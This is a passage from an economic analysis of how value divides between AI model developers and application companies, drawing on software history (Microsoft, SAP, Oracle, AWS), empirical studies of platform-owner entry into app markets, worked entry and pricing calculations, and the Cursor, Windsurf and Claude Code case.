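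The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that product quality contributed more to the success of Microsoft's applications than owning Windows did. Reviewers generally preferred Excel and Word for Windows to their rivals, and Microsoft's programs dominated the Macintosh, whose operating system Apple owned, before they dominated the PC. This is strong evidence that Microsoft could have won many customers without owning the platform. Owning Windows may still have given Microsoft an advantage in timing, because the company knew far more than Lotus about when Windows would be ready and how hard Microsoft would promote it.

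A change of platform had already displaced the leading applications once, without any help from the platform owner. VisiCalc was the leading spreadsheet on the Apple II, and WordStar the leading word processor on early small computers. When offices moved to the IBM PC, customers switched to 1-2-3 and WordPerfect, both made by independent companies. They switched applications again when offices moved to Windows. Customers who have to learn a new system anyway have less reason to keep their old application.

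### SAP, PeopleSoft and Siebel

Business applications such as accounting and payroll store their data in a database, often one made by another company. From the 1990s the leading database seller, Oracle, also sold business applications. It looked well placed to take over the market for software that ran on its product, as Microsoft had.

SAP kept its customers even though Oracle, one of its database suppliers, also sold competing applications. SAP's R/3 system, launched in 1992, could run on databases from Oracle, IBM, Microsoft and others. SAP's programmers wrote in its own programming language, and its software translated their requests for whichever database the customer had. The rules for approving an order or closing the books stayed in SAP's layer, so a customer could change database without rebuilding them. Switching to Oracle's applications would have meant redesigning much of how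 the company worked.

Oracle eventually bought competitors it had not beaten. In June 2003 it offered $5.1 billion for PeopleSoft, a specialist in personnel systems. PeopleSoft resisted for a year and a half, and the US Justice Department sued to block the purchase but lost. Oracle finally paid $10.3 billion. In 2005 it agreed to buy Siebel, which made software for managing customers, for about $5.85 billion. Shareholders of the two companies received about $16 billion in total, so the owners of an application company can capture a good deal of value even when it loses its independence.

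Siebel had been weakening before its sale to Oracle, mainly because of competition from other application companies rather than from Oracle. It had about 45% of its market in 2002 and then lost ground to SAP and to Salesforce, which delivered its software over the internet and spared customers a long installation.

*Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity* compares AI models to the databases of the late 1990s, when sellers competed on elaborate features until buyers stopped caring which one they had and concentrated on applications. Bersin, an analyst whose firm sells an AI product for personnel departments, offers this as a recollection, without figures. Databases remained a profitable business. Oracle's operating margin was about 38% in the year to May 2004, compared with about 27% in 2004 for SAP, which sold applications. Buyers could choose freely among databases before they installed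 one, but moving a working system later was risky, so Oracle kept collecting maintenance fees. The same could happen with models if companies write enough code around one.

SAP later went in the opposite direction, using its hold on customers' records to take over its database suppliers' business. In 2015 it released S/4HANA, a new version of its applications that runs only on SAP's own database, HANA. An application company that could run the insurer's claims on its own small model might likewise take over the model developer's business.

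### Amazon's cloud and the database companies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out computing and sells its own databases, which compete with other companies' products running on its computers. AWS controls the price of computing, the billing and the customer's overall account. Three competing database and search companies have taken different approaches.

Snowflake sells a data warehouse. Amazon launched a competing one, Redshift, in 2013, two years before Snowflake's product became generally available. Snowflake ran first on AWS and later on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so customers could use one product across all three. Snowflake's revenue was $3.6 billion in the year to January 2025. Amazon also benefits, because Snowflake agreed in 2023 to spend $2.5 billion on AWS over five years.

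MongoDB gave away its database under an open-source licence. In October 2018 it changed the terms so that anyone who offered the database as a service would have to publish the code for the whole service, including the parts used to manage it. In January 2019 Amazon introduced DocumentDB, which accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB but does not use the newly licensed code. The licence protected MongoDB's code but not the commands that other programs use to communicate with it. MongoDB's revenue still grew from about $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2.0 billion six years later. Most of that growth came from Atlas, its own cloud service, which runs on all three large clouds, though nobody can say how much the licence contributed.

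Elastic's search software, Elasticsearch, was also free to use, and Amazon began selling it as a service in 2015. Elastic changed its licence in January 2021. The change could not cover versions it had already released, so Amazon took the last free one and developed it into a competing product called OpenSearch. In 2024 Elastic added an open-source licence again. OpenSearch did not destroy Elastic, which had revenue of about $1.5 billion in the year to April 2025, but Amazon can keep offering OpenSearch without Elastic's permission.

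| Company | Latest year compared | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2024 | $107.6bn | 37% |
| Snowflake | to January 2025 | $3.6bn | –40% |
| MongoDB | to January 2025 | $2.0bn | –11% |
| Elastic | to April 2025 | $1.5bn | –4% |

Shares given to staff make up much of the three companies' costs. Without that expense, Snowflake would have roughly broken even and the other two would have made a profit. All three survived against a much larger platform owner and kept their customers, but when share pay is counted, the platform owner kept the margin.

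### How customers leave a platform

Platform owners lose their position too. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) examined thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than individual firms. A platform here includes the hardware, the programs written for it and the staff who know how to use it.

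A direct attack on an established platform usually fails because the newcomer would have to attract customers, programs and suppliers all at once. The successful challengers began with customers the established platform did not serve, built up their own programs and suppliers, and later moved into its market. Digital Equipment Corporation sold minicomputers to engineers before it competed for IBM's corporate customers. Personal computers started with hobbyists and reached offices when spreadsheets and word processors made them useful there.

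Control of a platform can also change hands without customers leaving it. When separate firms supply the main components, any of them may take over technical leadership, as Microsoft and Intel did from IBM in the PC. Separate firms also supply the parts behind the insurer's claims application, so the company that leads today might lose its position even if the insurer changes nothing.

Displacing an established platform takes a long time. Bresnahan and colleagues note that the serious threat to IBM's mainframes came about a decade after IBM decided to make a PC, and came more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs. A platform owner that sees the change coming can still fail. Microsoft built a separate internet group that grew to more than 4,000 people, and its browser took the largest market share, but the company gained only a small role in mass-market computing on the internet.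 Conflicts with the existing Windows business, similar to those at IBM, held the internet business back.

The insurer is therefore unlikely to replace its claims database suddenly. A more plausible threat to the vendor is an agent that staff first use for letters and reports. As the agent gains connections and instructions, it could eventually handle the claim while the database only stores it. The vendor has reason to watch what its customers do outside its product.

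### Railways, electricity and the other infrastructure industries

Software may be the wrong comparison for companies that have to spend billions before they sell anything. Only two of the six capital-heavy industries that Narayanan and Kapur compare with AI kept good margins.

| Industry | What happened to the companies that built it |
|---|---|
| Railways | American railway capital earned about 15% a year until 1860. Competition then squeezed margins and many companies went bankrupt |
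| Electricity | Builders ended up with thin margins |
| Telecoms and fibre | Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared |
| Airlines | Margins often did not cover the cost of capital |
| Cloud computing | Kept its margins through services that are hard to leave, charges for moving data out and spending commitments |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC kept its margins because it has almost no competition in the most advanced chips |

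On this evidence, a capital-heavy business can keep its profit if it has few competitors or, like software companies, makes it hard for customers to leave. Software also has advantages that AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapur attribute software's gross margins of 75% or more to copies that cost nothing to make, high switching costs and products that keep their value for decades. The claims application incurs a model cost on every claim, which holds its gross margin at 67%, and the model loses its value quickly.

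The competing explanation is regulation. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how it helped to stop railways and electricity companies from taking a share of their customers' gains. Railways had to charge reasonable rates based on weight and distance, and could not ask for part of the value of a farmer's crop. State commissions capped electricity prices. Telecoms companies mostly charged successful and unsuccessful websites the same rates for bandwidth, and faced technical and regulatory barriers to running websites themselves. Brookings' *Happy anniversary Alexander Graham Bell* describes a similar shift of economic value from telephone networks to the applications that run on them.

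Regulation seems to be only part of the explanation. Railways were already going bankrupt in the 1870s because of competition and debt, while the first federal law on railway rates passed in 1887 and had little effect for almost two decades. Regulation mattered more afterwards, when seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the American network and could otherwise have raised prices. In telecoms, overbuilding alone could have caused the price crash.

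The lack of a regulator matters little while many AI developers compete, but if the market later shrinks to two or three, the history of regulated railways will be a poor guide to what they can charge. Kshirsagar also expects a crash to leave less for newcomers to use, because fibre and track lasted for decades, while AI chips may be useful for one to three years.

### Conditions under which applications kept the profit

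The software cases suggest a few conditions to look for, each listed in the last column as a question about the company that sells the insurer its claims application.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing or not enough | What to ask about the claims application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application holds the customer's records and rules | SAP held the accounts and the approval rules | Users of 1-2-3 had their own files, and Excel could open them | Does the application or the claims database hold the official decision? |
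| It runs on several competing platforms | SAP on several databases, Snowflake and MongoDB on three clouds | WordPerfect ran on many systems but came late to Windows | Has the company moved live claims between two developers' models? |
| The platform changes slowly | Databases kept a common query language for decades | Offices went from DOS to Windows in a few years | How much did the company have to rebuild after the last model release? |
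| Competitors can't assemble the same product | Apple wrote the iPod's software | Any maker could buy Windows and an Intel processor | Could a competitor get the same model and the same connectors? |
| The platform owner can't copy the interface or code | SAP's value was mostly in the rules inside each customer's system | Amazon copied MongoDB's commands and kept an old version of Elasticsearch | Which parts would a competitor have to build again? |

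These conditions are hard to separate. SAP met almost all of them, so its success doesn't show which one mattered most. WordPerfect is more informative because it ran on many kinds of computer and still failed. This suggests that running on several platforms protects a company only if its product works well on the one its customers are moving to. The condition in the first row looks strongest for business software, although IBM's PC division and PortalPlayer are not tests of it because they had no records to hold.

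Earning money for a platform owner gave an application company only weak protection from the owner's competing products. Amazon sells computing to Snowflake but also develops Redshift, a rival data warehouse. Microsoft sold DOS or Windows to most WordPerfect users but also wanted the revenue from selling them a word processor.

The claims application currently does badly on the first condition because another vendor's database holds the official record. It can meet the second by testing two models and keeping its instructions in a form both can use. If it also collects the reasons behind each decision, and the insurer can't easily take them elsewhere, it comes closer to SAP's position. That difficulty in moving them would also raise the application's price at renewal.

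### Where AI differs from earlier platforms

A database could store an insurance claim but could not decide whether to pay it. Oracle had to write or buy separate programs to do that, just as Microsoft had to build Excel separately from Windows. A frontier model can read the claim, compare it with the policy and draft the decision, which is most of what the insurer is buying. The claims application supplies the connectors, permissions, instructions and checks, but the model does much of the reasoning. Kshirsagar contrasts this with Netflix, which rented Amazon's computers but ran its own code on them.

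The insurer could therefore give a model its claims manual and a connector instead of using the application. Suppose this saved $6 a claim, or $5 after the $1 model bill. The application saves $10, so the insurer would pay up to $5 for it, and the current price of $3 is low enough to compete with this alternative. If the next model saved $8 without the application, the application company could charge at most $3. If it saved $9, the company could charge at most $2 and would keep only $1 after paying for its own model. But if that model also improved the application, raising its saving to $12, the company could charge up to $4.

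No earlier platform could reduce the value of the applications on it just by improving. Models also change faster than earlier platforms did. Lotus released its Windows version four years after Excel for Windows, which was too late. A frontier model's share of revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace halves in about 12 weeks. But a new model is much easier to adopt than Windows was. Lotus had to rewrite its program, whereas the claims application may need only new instructions and a test on old claims. Frequent model releases are therefore less dangerous to application companies than the third condition in the table suggests, unless a release makes their own work unnecessary.

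Model developers can also see more of their customers' business than earlier platform owners could. A railway had little idea which farms were profitable, and Microsoft could not watch people use Lotus 1-2-3. A model developer bills by the token, so it knows which application companies are growing fastest, even if its contracts forbid it to train on their data. Kshirsagar expects the large cloud companies to use such information to choose where to compete. He describes the model developers as subordinate to those companies, a description that fits Anthropic less well now that it sells through several clouds.

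Garicano and Saa-Requejo see the organisation as the bottleneck and doubt that better models will change most markets quickly. They argue that moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little compared with redesigning the work around the model. The large difference between models on freelance projects is evidence against this for work that one person can hand over and check. The evidence is weaker for claims handling, where somebody must have the authority to pay and answer for mistakes.

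The software cases differ in a similar way. One office worker could start using Excel and open the old files the same afternoon. Replacing SAP required the finance, purchasing and warehouse departments to change together, and a better database did not make them agree. A claims application that only drafts letters for individual handlers is more like Excel. One that also sets payment limits, records approvals and passes disputed claims between departments is more like SAP, so its owner has more time to respond to the model developer's next release.

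## What studies measured when platform owners entered application markets

Researchers call it entry when a platform owner starts to compete with the companies that build on its platform, as Microsoft did with Excel. They have measured how often this happens and how it affects those companies, mostly in online shops and app stores, where the prices, rankings and updates of thousands of small products are public. They have much less data on business software.

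### Which products Amazon entered

Amazon sells goods itself and also runs a marketplace for outside sellers. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products in June 2013 that only outside sellers offered, in categories such as toys and electronics. By April 2014 Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them itself, or 3%. The rate varied by subcategory, from zero in five of them, including watches, to 7.3%. If Amazon continued at 3% every ten months, it would be selling about one in six of the products within five years.

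Some products were at greater risk than others. These figures compare products that are alike in the other respects the study recorded.

| Difference between two products | Change in the odds of Amazon's entry |
|---|---|
| Average customer rating above 4, compared with no rating | +25% |
| Twice as many sellers | +22% |
| Twice the price | +18% |
| Twice the sales rank (a higher number means fewer sales) | –10% |
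| Sellers answer one more customer question a month | –10% |
| Seller pays Amazon to store and ship the product | –8% |

Amazon mostly chose to sell products that were already successful, which suggests that it wanted their profit and was not trying to replace poor ones. Competition among existing sellers did not deter it. Zhu and Liu treat the number of shoppers' questions that sellers answer as a sign of how much work a product takes to sell, and conclude that Amazon avoids products that need a lot of it. The effect was small, since one more answer a month would lower a 3% chance of entry to about 2.7%. Setting up a claims application takes far more work than answering shoppers' questions, so it may protect sellers more, but the study does not measure how much.

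Intel, by contrast, generally stayed out of the markets of companies that made devices for computers with its processors, according to a 2007 field study by Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson. Those companies had to invest heavily in products that worked only with Intel's technology, and Intel needed them to keep doing so. It competed mainly where a product contained a new interface to the platform, and even then it used its internal organisation to signal that it wanted the outside companies to make money. The study covers only Intel and has no entry rate to compare with Amazon's 3%.

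Application companies also invest heavily in building on models, but much of what they build would also work with a competing developer's model. A model developer therefore gains less than Intel did from encouraging this investment, but application companies that feel threatened can more easily buy their tokens elsewhere.

### What happened to Amazon's sellers

To measure the effects of entry, Zhu and Liu matched almost every product Amazon had started selling with a similar one it had not. Prices were about the same in both groups, but shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average for the products Amazon sold. Those products also had sales ranks 57% lower, which means higher sales. A product that would have ranked 10,000th would rank about 4,300th.

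Outside sellers benefited less from this growth. More than 40% of products in both groups lost their original seller within ten months, and the share was 6 percentage points higher among products Amazon had started selling. Sellers who faced Amazon also cut the number of products they offered by 24.1% compared with other sellers.

The study sampled only 0.5% of the products in each subcategory, so Amazon may have entered many more of each affected seller's products than the average of 1.6 found in the sample. The 24.1% cut may therefore be a less extreme reaction than that average suggests. The study also has no data on sellers' profits.

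Matching can't rule out a hidden factor that both attracted Amazon and affected sales. Zhu and Liu calculate that such a factor would have to change the odds of entry by between 30% and more than 100%, depending on the result, to explain the effects away. They consider this unlikely because the factor would also have to predict the outcome almost perfectly. Still, a high customer rating alone changes the odds of entry by 25%, so the results that a 30% change could explain away are less secure than the rest.

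### Developers who expected Google to enter

Companies may change their plans before the platform owner enters their market. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) studied Android app developers who had reason to expect competition from Google. Because Google and Apple often copy each other, the researchers assumed that Android developers began to worry when Apple released its own app on the iPhone. They found 31 such releases between 2007 and 2015. Google entered the same market in 84% of cases, and Apple was first in 80% of those. Google therefore followed about four times in five when Apple moved first.

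The researchers examined three of these markets in detail: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that locks a device into one app. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if threatened apps went from 100 updates a month to 98 while similar apps went from 100 to 103, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 5%, because the threatened apps would presumably have reached 103 otherwise.

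| Response to the threat | Average affected developer | Developers whose threatened apps were popular |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation on threatened apps | –5.1% | +7.8% |
| Innovation on existing apps in other markets | +4% | +15% |
| Price of threatened apps | +1.8% | – |
| New apps | +3% to +10% | – |

The average developer moved effort out of the market Google threatened to enter and charged remaining customers there slightly more. Developers with popular apps worked harder on them. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers wanted to be strong competitors if Google stayed out and attractive to buy if it entered.

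A 1.8% increase on the insurer's $3 a claim is only about 5 cents. A drop in development work could matter more, because a claims application needs new instructions and tests whenever a model changes. An insurer can ask its supplier how many engineers work on the product now and how many did a year ago. Three kinds of phone app, including flashlight apps, are weak evidence about how a company with a few large customers would respond.

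### Google Photos, Instagram and growing demand

Google's entry into photography apps in 2015 seems to have encouraged innovation among competing apps. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 apps and estimated that the release of Google Photos raised the likelihood of a major update to competing apps by 9.6%. The effect was stronger for larger developers and those with more varied products. According to a university summary of the research (Maryland Smith, 2019), there was little sign that developers were just trying to keep up with Google. The researchers attribute the updates to the extra attention that Google's release brought to photography apps.

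Established developers innovated more in both studies, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. Photo apps can also differ in more ways than flashlight apps, which have little room for improvement. But the Google Photos study covers only three months on either side of the release, and a developer could keep updating an app for three months and then give up.

Updates also cost money, so they are a poor measure of value capture. Jamison, Tecza and Wang found that a new Google app reduced the number of people using competing Android apps, probably because users switched to Google's. Rivals of a Google app may therefore release more updates for fewer users. Apple's own apps, by contrast, had positive effects on outside developers.

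After buying Instagram in 2012, Facebook connected it to its social network more closely than it did other companies' photo apps. Li and Agarwal (2017), in *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, found a large increase in the use of Instagram for sharing photos on Facebook. Large independent photo apps also gained, while small ones lost. Zhu and Liu explain that the purchase attracted people who had not used any photo-sharing app before. Averaging the results for all rivals could have hidden the harm to small ones.

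An application company can therefore gain from a platform owner's entry if market growth more than offsets the share the owner takes. Suppose AI applications handle 10 million insurance claims a year, and the company in the running example handles 1 million of them. The model developer then launches its own claims application. The table shows how many claims the company would handle if it kept a tenth of those the developer didn't take.

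| Claims handled by all AI applications | Developer takes 30% | Developer takes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million, no growth | 0.7 million | 0.4 million |
| 20 million | 1.4 million | 0.8 million |
| 30 million | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |

If the developer takes 60% of the market, the market has to grow 2.5-fold for the company to return to 1 million claims. If gross profit stays at $2 per claim, the company would make $0.8m a year on 0.4 million claims and $2.4m on 1.2 million. The Instagram result suggests that a small company would keep less than a tenth of the remaining market and a large one would keep more. The developer would probably also push down prices, so the company might need even more growth to keep its profit.

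### Separate apps and built-in features

Most of these studies cover one to three markets, so an unusual case can drive the result. Leyden (2026) examined 22 cases in which Apple entered a market in its own App Store between September 2016 and April 2021. Developers call this "sherlocking", after Apple's Sherlock search tool, which took over the functions of an independent program called Watson. Ten entries were separate apps and twelve were features built into the operating system. The study compares developers' responses with those in comparable markets on Google's app store.

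An earlier draft by Leyden, which covered 23 entries, found that developers' responses varied widely and that many markets showed none. This suggests the dramatic cases are not typical. Where developers did not respond, they may have lost nothing, or they may have lost users without changing their apps.

The kind of entry also seems to matter. In another draft by Leyden, built-in features affected developers' prices much more than separate apps did. A feature reaches every user with the next system update, while people have to choose to install a separate app. But the price comparison depends on how the study selects and sorts its cases. The January 2026 draft counted 14 separate apps and 9 features, compared with 10 and 12 in the July draft.

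Companies with customers on another platform have more choices. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) found that when Apple launched its Files app, developers who also worked on another platform repositioned their products, while those who depended on the App Store concentrated harder on what they already did. Developers showed no meaningful response when Microsoft and SanDisk, large companies that did not own the store, released apps there. The reaction therefore seems to depend on who owns the platform as well as on the size of the new competitor.

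### Software companies that joined SAP's programme

The closest studies to enterprise AI measure partnership with a platform owner rather than competition from one. SAP certifies independent products that work with its software. *Cocreation of Value in a Platform Ecosystem* (Ceccagnoli, Forman and colleagues, 2012) followed 1,210 small software companies from 1996 to 2004. Those that joined SAP's programme had higher sales afterwards and were more likely to go public. The gains were larger for companies with more patents and copyrights, or with stronger trademarks and consulting services.

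Partnership may not have caused all of these gains. A company that was already growing had more reason to seek certification, and SAP had more reason to want it as a partner. The gains may also have depended on conditions before 2004, when SAP was still adding many new customers.

*Appropriability Mechanisms and the Platform Partnership Decision* (Huang, Ceccagnoli and colleagues, 2013) found that companies with patents, copyrights or strong customer service were more likely to become SAP partners, probably because SAP would find it harder to copy their products or take over their customers. An earlier draft covering 1,201 companies, *Participation in a Platform Ecosystem*, found that intellectual property and customer service could substitute for each other, so companies strong in one depended less on the other. Companies that competed more directly with SAP were less likely to join, while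 those whose target industries already used a lot of SAP software were more likely to.

The companies most exposed to competition from SAP tended not to become partners, so the partners' gains are probably larger than an exposed company could expect. A start-up whose product a model developer could sell next resembles the companies that did not partner.

The claims application has little legal protection for its main assets. Copyright may cover the wording of its instructions but not the method behind them, so a competitor could write its own version. The company therefore has to rely on service, such as staff who understand the insurer's rules, fix errors quickly and help with audits. In the SAP studies, this kind of strength could make up for a lack of patents. Platform owners can also reassure partners by giving up some control of the platform. In a later article, Ceccagnoli and colleagues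 argue that this reassurance matters less to partners with strong intellectual property rights, so application companies with weak rights have more reason to look for platforms that offer it.

### From marketplaces to models

*Friends or foes?*, Zhu's 2019 survey, found that the reasons for entry and its effects vary between platforms. Model developers differ from Amazon, Apple and Google in several ways, some of which favour the developers and others the companies that hold an organisation's context.

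Amazon decides which seller appears first on a product page, and Zhu and Liu observed Amazon making itself the default seller even when a well-rated competitor was cheaper. A model developer has no such control when an insurer buys software through a tender. Poor placement should therefore harm application companies less than it harms Amazon's sellers, except where customers find applications through the developer's own chat product or store.

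Amazon's sellers and Apple's developers also depend on the platform to reach customers, but the claims company already has a contract with the insurer and could replace the underlying model. If it has tested another model, it is more like the developers in the Files study who had a second platform than like the typical app developer.

Amazon's 3% entry rate is a poor guide to how often model developers will enter application markets. Amazon had to find a supplier for each product, so it could enter only a small number at a time. A better general model may do part of the work of many applications at once, without a launch date that researchers could record. Apple's built-in features are the nearest equivalent, and they had the stronger effect on prices. But those features worked as soon as a phone was updated, whereas a model needs an insurer's records, permissions and approval rules before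 it can settle claims.

Average effects across thousands of apps understate the risk to a company with a few big customers. An app with a million users loses them one by one, and a 5% decline leaves most of its income, whereas a start-up whose only customer is a large insurer may lose all of its income at renewal. These studies also followed developers for months, while enterprise contracts often last for years, so they could miss losses that occur at renewal.

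An investor could apply the difference-in-differences method to a model developer's launches. Suppose a developer releases a claims product, and over the following year annual growth falls from 80% to 60% at claims-software companies and from 80% to 70% at comparable legal-software companies. The estimated effect of the launch is the extra fall of 10 percentage points at the claims companies. The estimate would be unreliable if the developer released a better model on the same day, because the model might help one group more than the other. It would probably also be too small if the legal companies expected to be next and had already begun moving their engineers to other products.

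## Judging whether a model developer will sell the application itself

A developer that already supplies the claims market could lose business by entering it, because it would be competing with its own customers, the application companies. An outsider can estimate whether entry would be worthwhile by comparing the developer's profit as a supplier with its likely profit as a competitor.

### The entry calculation

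Suppose application companies handle 10 million claims a year with one developer's model, and the developer earns a gross profit of $0.50 on each. It considers selling its own claims product for $2, the price competition allowed at the insurer's renewal. After paying $0.50 for computing and $0.40 for support staff, it would keep $1.10 a claim. Some application companies would then stop buying its model, so half of the claims it didn't win would move to other models.

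| | Stays a supplier | Enters, wins 30% | Enters, wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from its own claims product | $0 | $3.30m | $2.20m |
| Profit from application companies that stay | $5.00m | $1.75m | $2.00m |
| Total | $5.00m | $5.05m | $4.20m |

The break-even share is about 29%. In general, entry is profitable if the developer's share exceeds *md* / (*a* − *m*(1 − *d*)), where *m* is its profit per claim as a supplier, *a* is its profit per claim on its own product, and *d* is the fraction of the remaining claims that it loses as a supplier. At a 30% share, the gain of $50,000 wouldn't pay for one engineer. If building and selling the product costs $1m a year, the developer needs a 41% share to break even.

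Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving out that fixed cost, moves the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Share the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Half of the remaining claims leave | 29% |
| A quarter of them leave | 17% |
| All of them leave | 45% |
| Another developer enters first and takes 30% of the market | 21% |
| Competition cuts the model's price from $1 to $0.70 | 14% |

Application companies that can easily change models are therefore safer, because their supplier puts more of its income at risk by competing with them. But easy switching also lowers model prices. In the last row, the developer earns only $0.20 a claim as a supplier. Rival applications pass the saving on to insurers, which cuts the developer's profit on its own product to $0.80. Entry still becomes much more attractive, because a developer with a thin margin on tokens has little supply income to lose.

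Several developers can end up in a market that each would rather leave alone, because once a rival has entered, a developer loses some token income whether or not it follows (see the row about another developer).

### When one owner can charge less than two

Entry can also enlarge the market. When a supplier and its customer both have some power over price, each adds a margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Economists call this double marginalisation. Joseph Spengler used it in 1950 to argue that a merger between a supplier and its customer can lower prices.

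Suppose there is only one developer and one claims application. Insurers would automate 8 million claims at $2.50 each, and each $0.25 increase in price would reduce that number by 1 million. Computing costs $0.50 a claim, and the application company has no other costs.

| | Price to insurers | Claims a year | Developer's profit | Application company's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
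| Two companies | $3.50 | 4 million | $8m | $4m | $12m |
| One owner | $2.50 | 8 million | – | – | $16m |

If the developer and the application company are separate, the developer earns the most by charging $2.50 for the model. The application company then adds $1, so customers pay $3.50. A single owner charges $2.50, sells twice as much and earns more than the two companies combined.

The two companies could get the same result from a better contract. If the developer sold the model at its computing cost and charged a fixed annual fee, the application company would choose $2.50 by itself, and any fee between $8m and $12m would leave neither worse off. Discounts for committed spending work partly in this way. The gain also shrinks when developers compete, because the developer's margin is already smaller. Double marginalisation is therefore a weak reason to expect entry where models are close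 substitutes.

A developer that sells both the model and the application can also squeeze the margins of application companies that buy its model. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic lost $100 on a heavy user whose $200 plan covered tokens with a list price of $600. An application company that bought those tokens at a 30% discount and matched the $200 price would lose $220. European courts have treated such a squeeze by a dominant supplier as an abuse. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected such claims against suppliers that had no antitrust duty to sell to the rival.

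### Depending on a rival for supply

Hold-up is the risk that a supplier changes the terms after its customer has made an investment that is worth less with any other supplier. Suppose the claims company serves ten insurers and must spend $50,000 per insurer to adapt and check its product on another model. Its supplier could raise the annual bill by almost $500,000 before switching models would pay for itself within a year.

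Besides raising prices, a supplier can ration capacity, withhold new models or end the contract at short notice. Any of these can do more damage than a price increase, because the application company may need months to test a replacement. Owning both the model and application businesses removes these risks, and Xu and colleagues' model of learning gives another reason to combine them when experience with an AI model is valuable.

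A developer has its own reasons to remain a supplier. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* uses a four-step model to work out what a developer earns by selling to two firms that compete, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters do in law.

1. The developer sets one price for fine-tuning and another for inference, which means running the finished model.
2. Each firm decides how much of its own data to prepare and use for fine-tuning. One unit of data raises the quality of its product by one unit, and both sides' costs rise with the square of the volume.
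3. After seeing each other's quality, the firms set their prices.
4. Customers choose. A firm's demand rises with its quality and falls with its price, and it also depends on how it compares with the other firm on each.

The more strongly customers respond to differences in quality, the more data the firms pay to have the model fine-tuned on. The table puts illustrative values into the paper's formulas, with a base quality of 1, a computing cost coefficient of 1 and a data preparation coefficient of 2. Customers don't compare the firms' prices in either case.

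| | Customers ignore differences in quality | Customers compare quality |
|---|---|---|
| Price of fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Data each firm uses | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Developer's profit | 1.11 | 1.29 |

Competition on quality improves both firms' products but lowers their profits, and the lost profit goes to the developer. This result holds generally in the paper. The effects of price competition are less predictable, and under some cost conditions it raises the firms' profits and lowers the developer's. Falling computing costs always help the developer but may hurt the firms.

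The developer in this model never sells an application, so the paper can't predict whether a developer will start selling one. It does show that doing so would put good business at risk, because two suppliers that serve law firms and compete on quality are excellent customers, and selling to them doesn't require the developer to hire lawyers. The weakest assumption is that there is only one developer, since a second would limit both of the first one's prices.

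### Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code

Programming is the market where model developers have gone furthest into applications. Anysphere's editor, Cursor, grew by reselling other companies' models inside a better tool. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in January 2025 and reached $500 million by May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*. It passed $1 billion in November.

Much of that money went to model developers. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 30%, of Anthropic's $4 billion run-rate. Anthropic's accounts later showed that two customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. If Cursor was one of them, it probably paid Anthropic most of what it earned that year.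 In June 2025, Anysphere, Cursor's maker, replaced a fixed allowance of requests with usage limits, and it apologised for how it handled the change. Press reports in April 2026 said that Anysphere's gross margin had only recently turned positive and that it still lost money on individual programmers.

Anthropic supplied models to Cursor and Copilot, then began competing with them through Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests code. It released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone in May. Futurum Group reports that the product reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the same February figure. That is about twice what Cursor and Copilot together had been bringing in for Anthropic, so entering the market would have increased its revenue even if both customers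 had left completely. The effect on profit is less clear, because flat subscriptions can lose money on heavy users.

Windsurf, a smaller competitor to Cursor, is a clear case of hold-up. In June 2025 its chief executive said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Press reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and added that computing capacity was scarce. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its leaders, and the start-up Cognition bought what remained. Anthropic then restored access.

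Cursor had more ways to respond. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Cursor made it the default in place of Claude Sonnet 4. Sacra estimates that GPT-5's average cost was 40–45% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In October Cursor released its own model, Composer. Composer 2 followed in March 2026. After a user noticed, Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Because the weights were open, no supplier could cut off Cursor's access to them. Cursor charged $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

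Cursor still lacked the computing to go much further. In April 2026 it began training models on the data centres of SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reports that SpaceX held the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together. SpaceX chose to buy, and the all-share deal closed on August 14 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026). That was about 23 times Cursor's $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from businesses. SpaceX's prospectus also gave model training as a motive, since programmers' work produces structured data and quick feedback.

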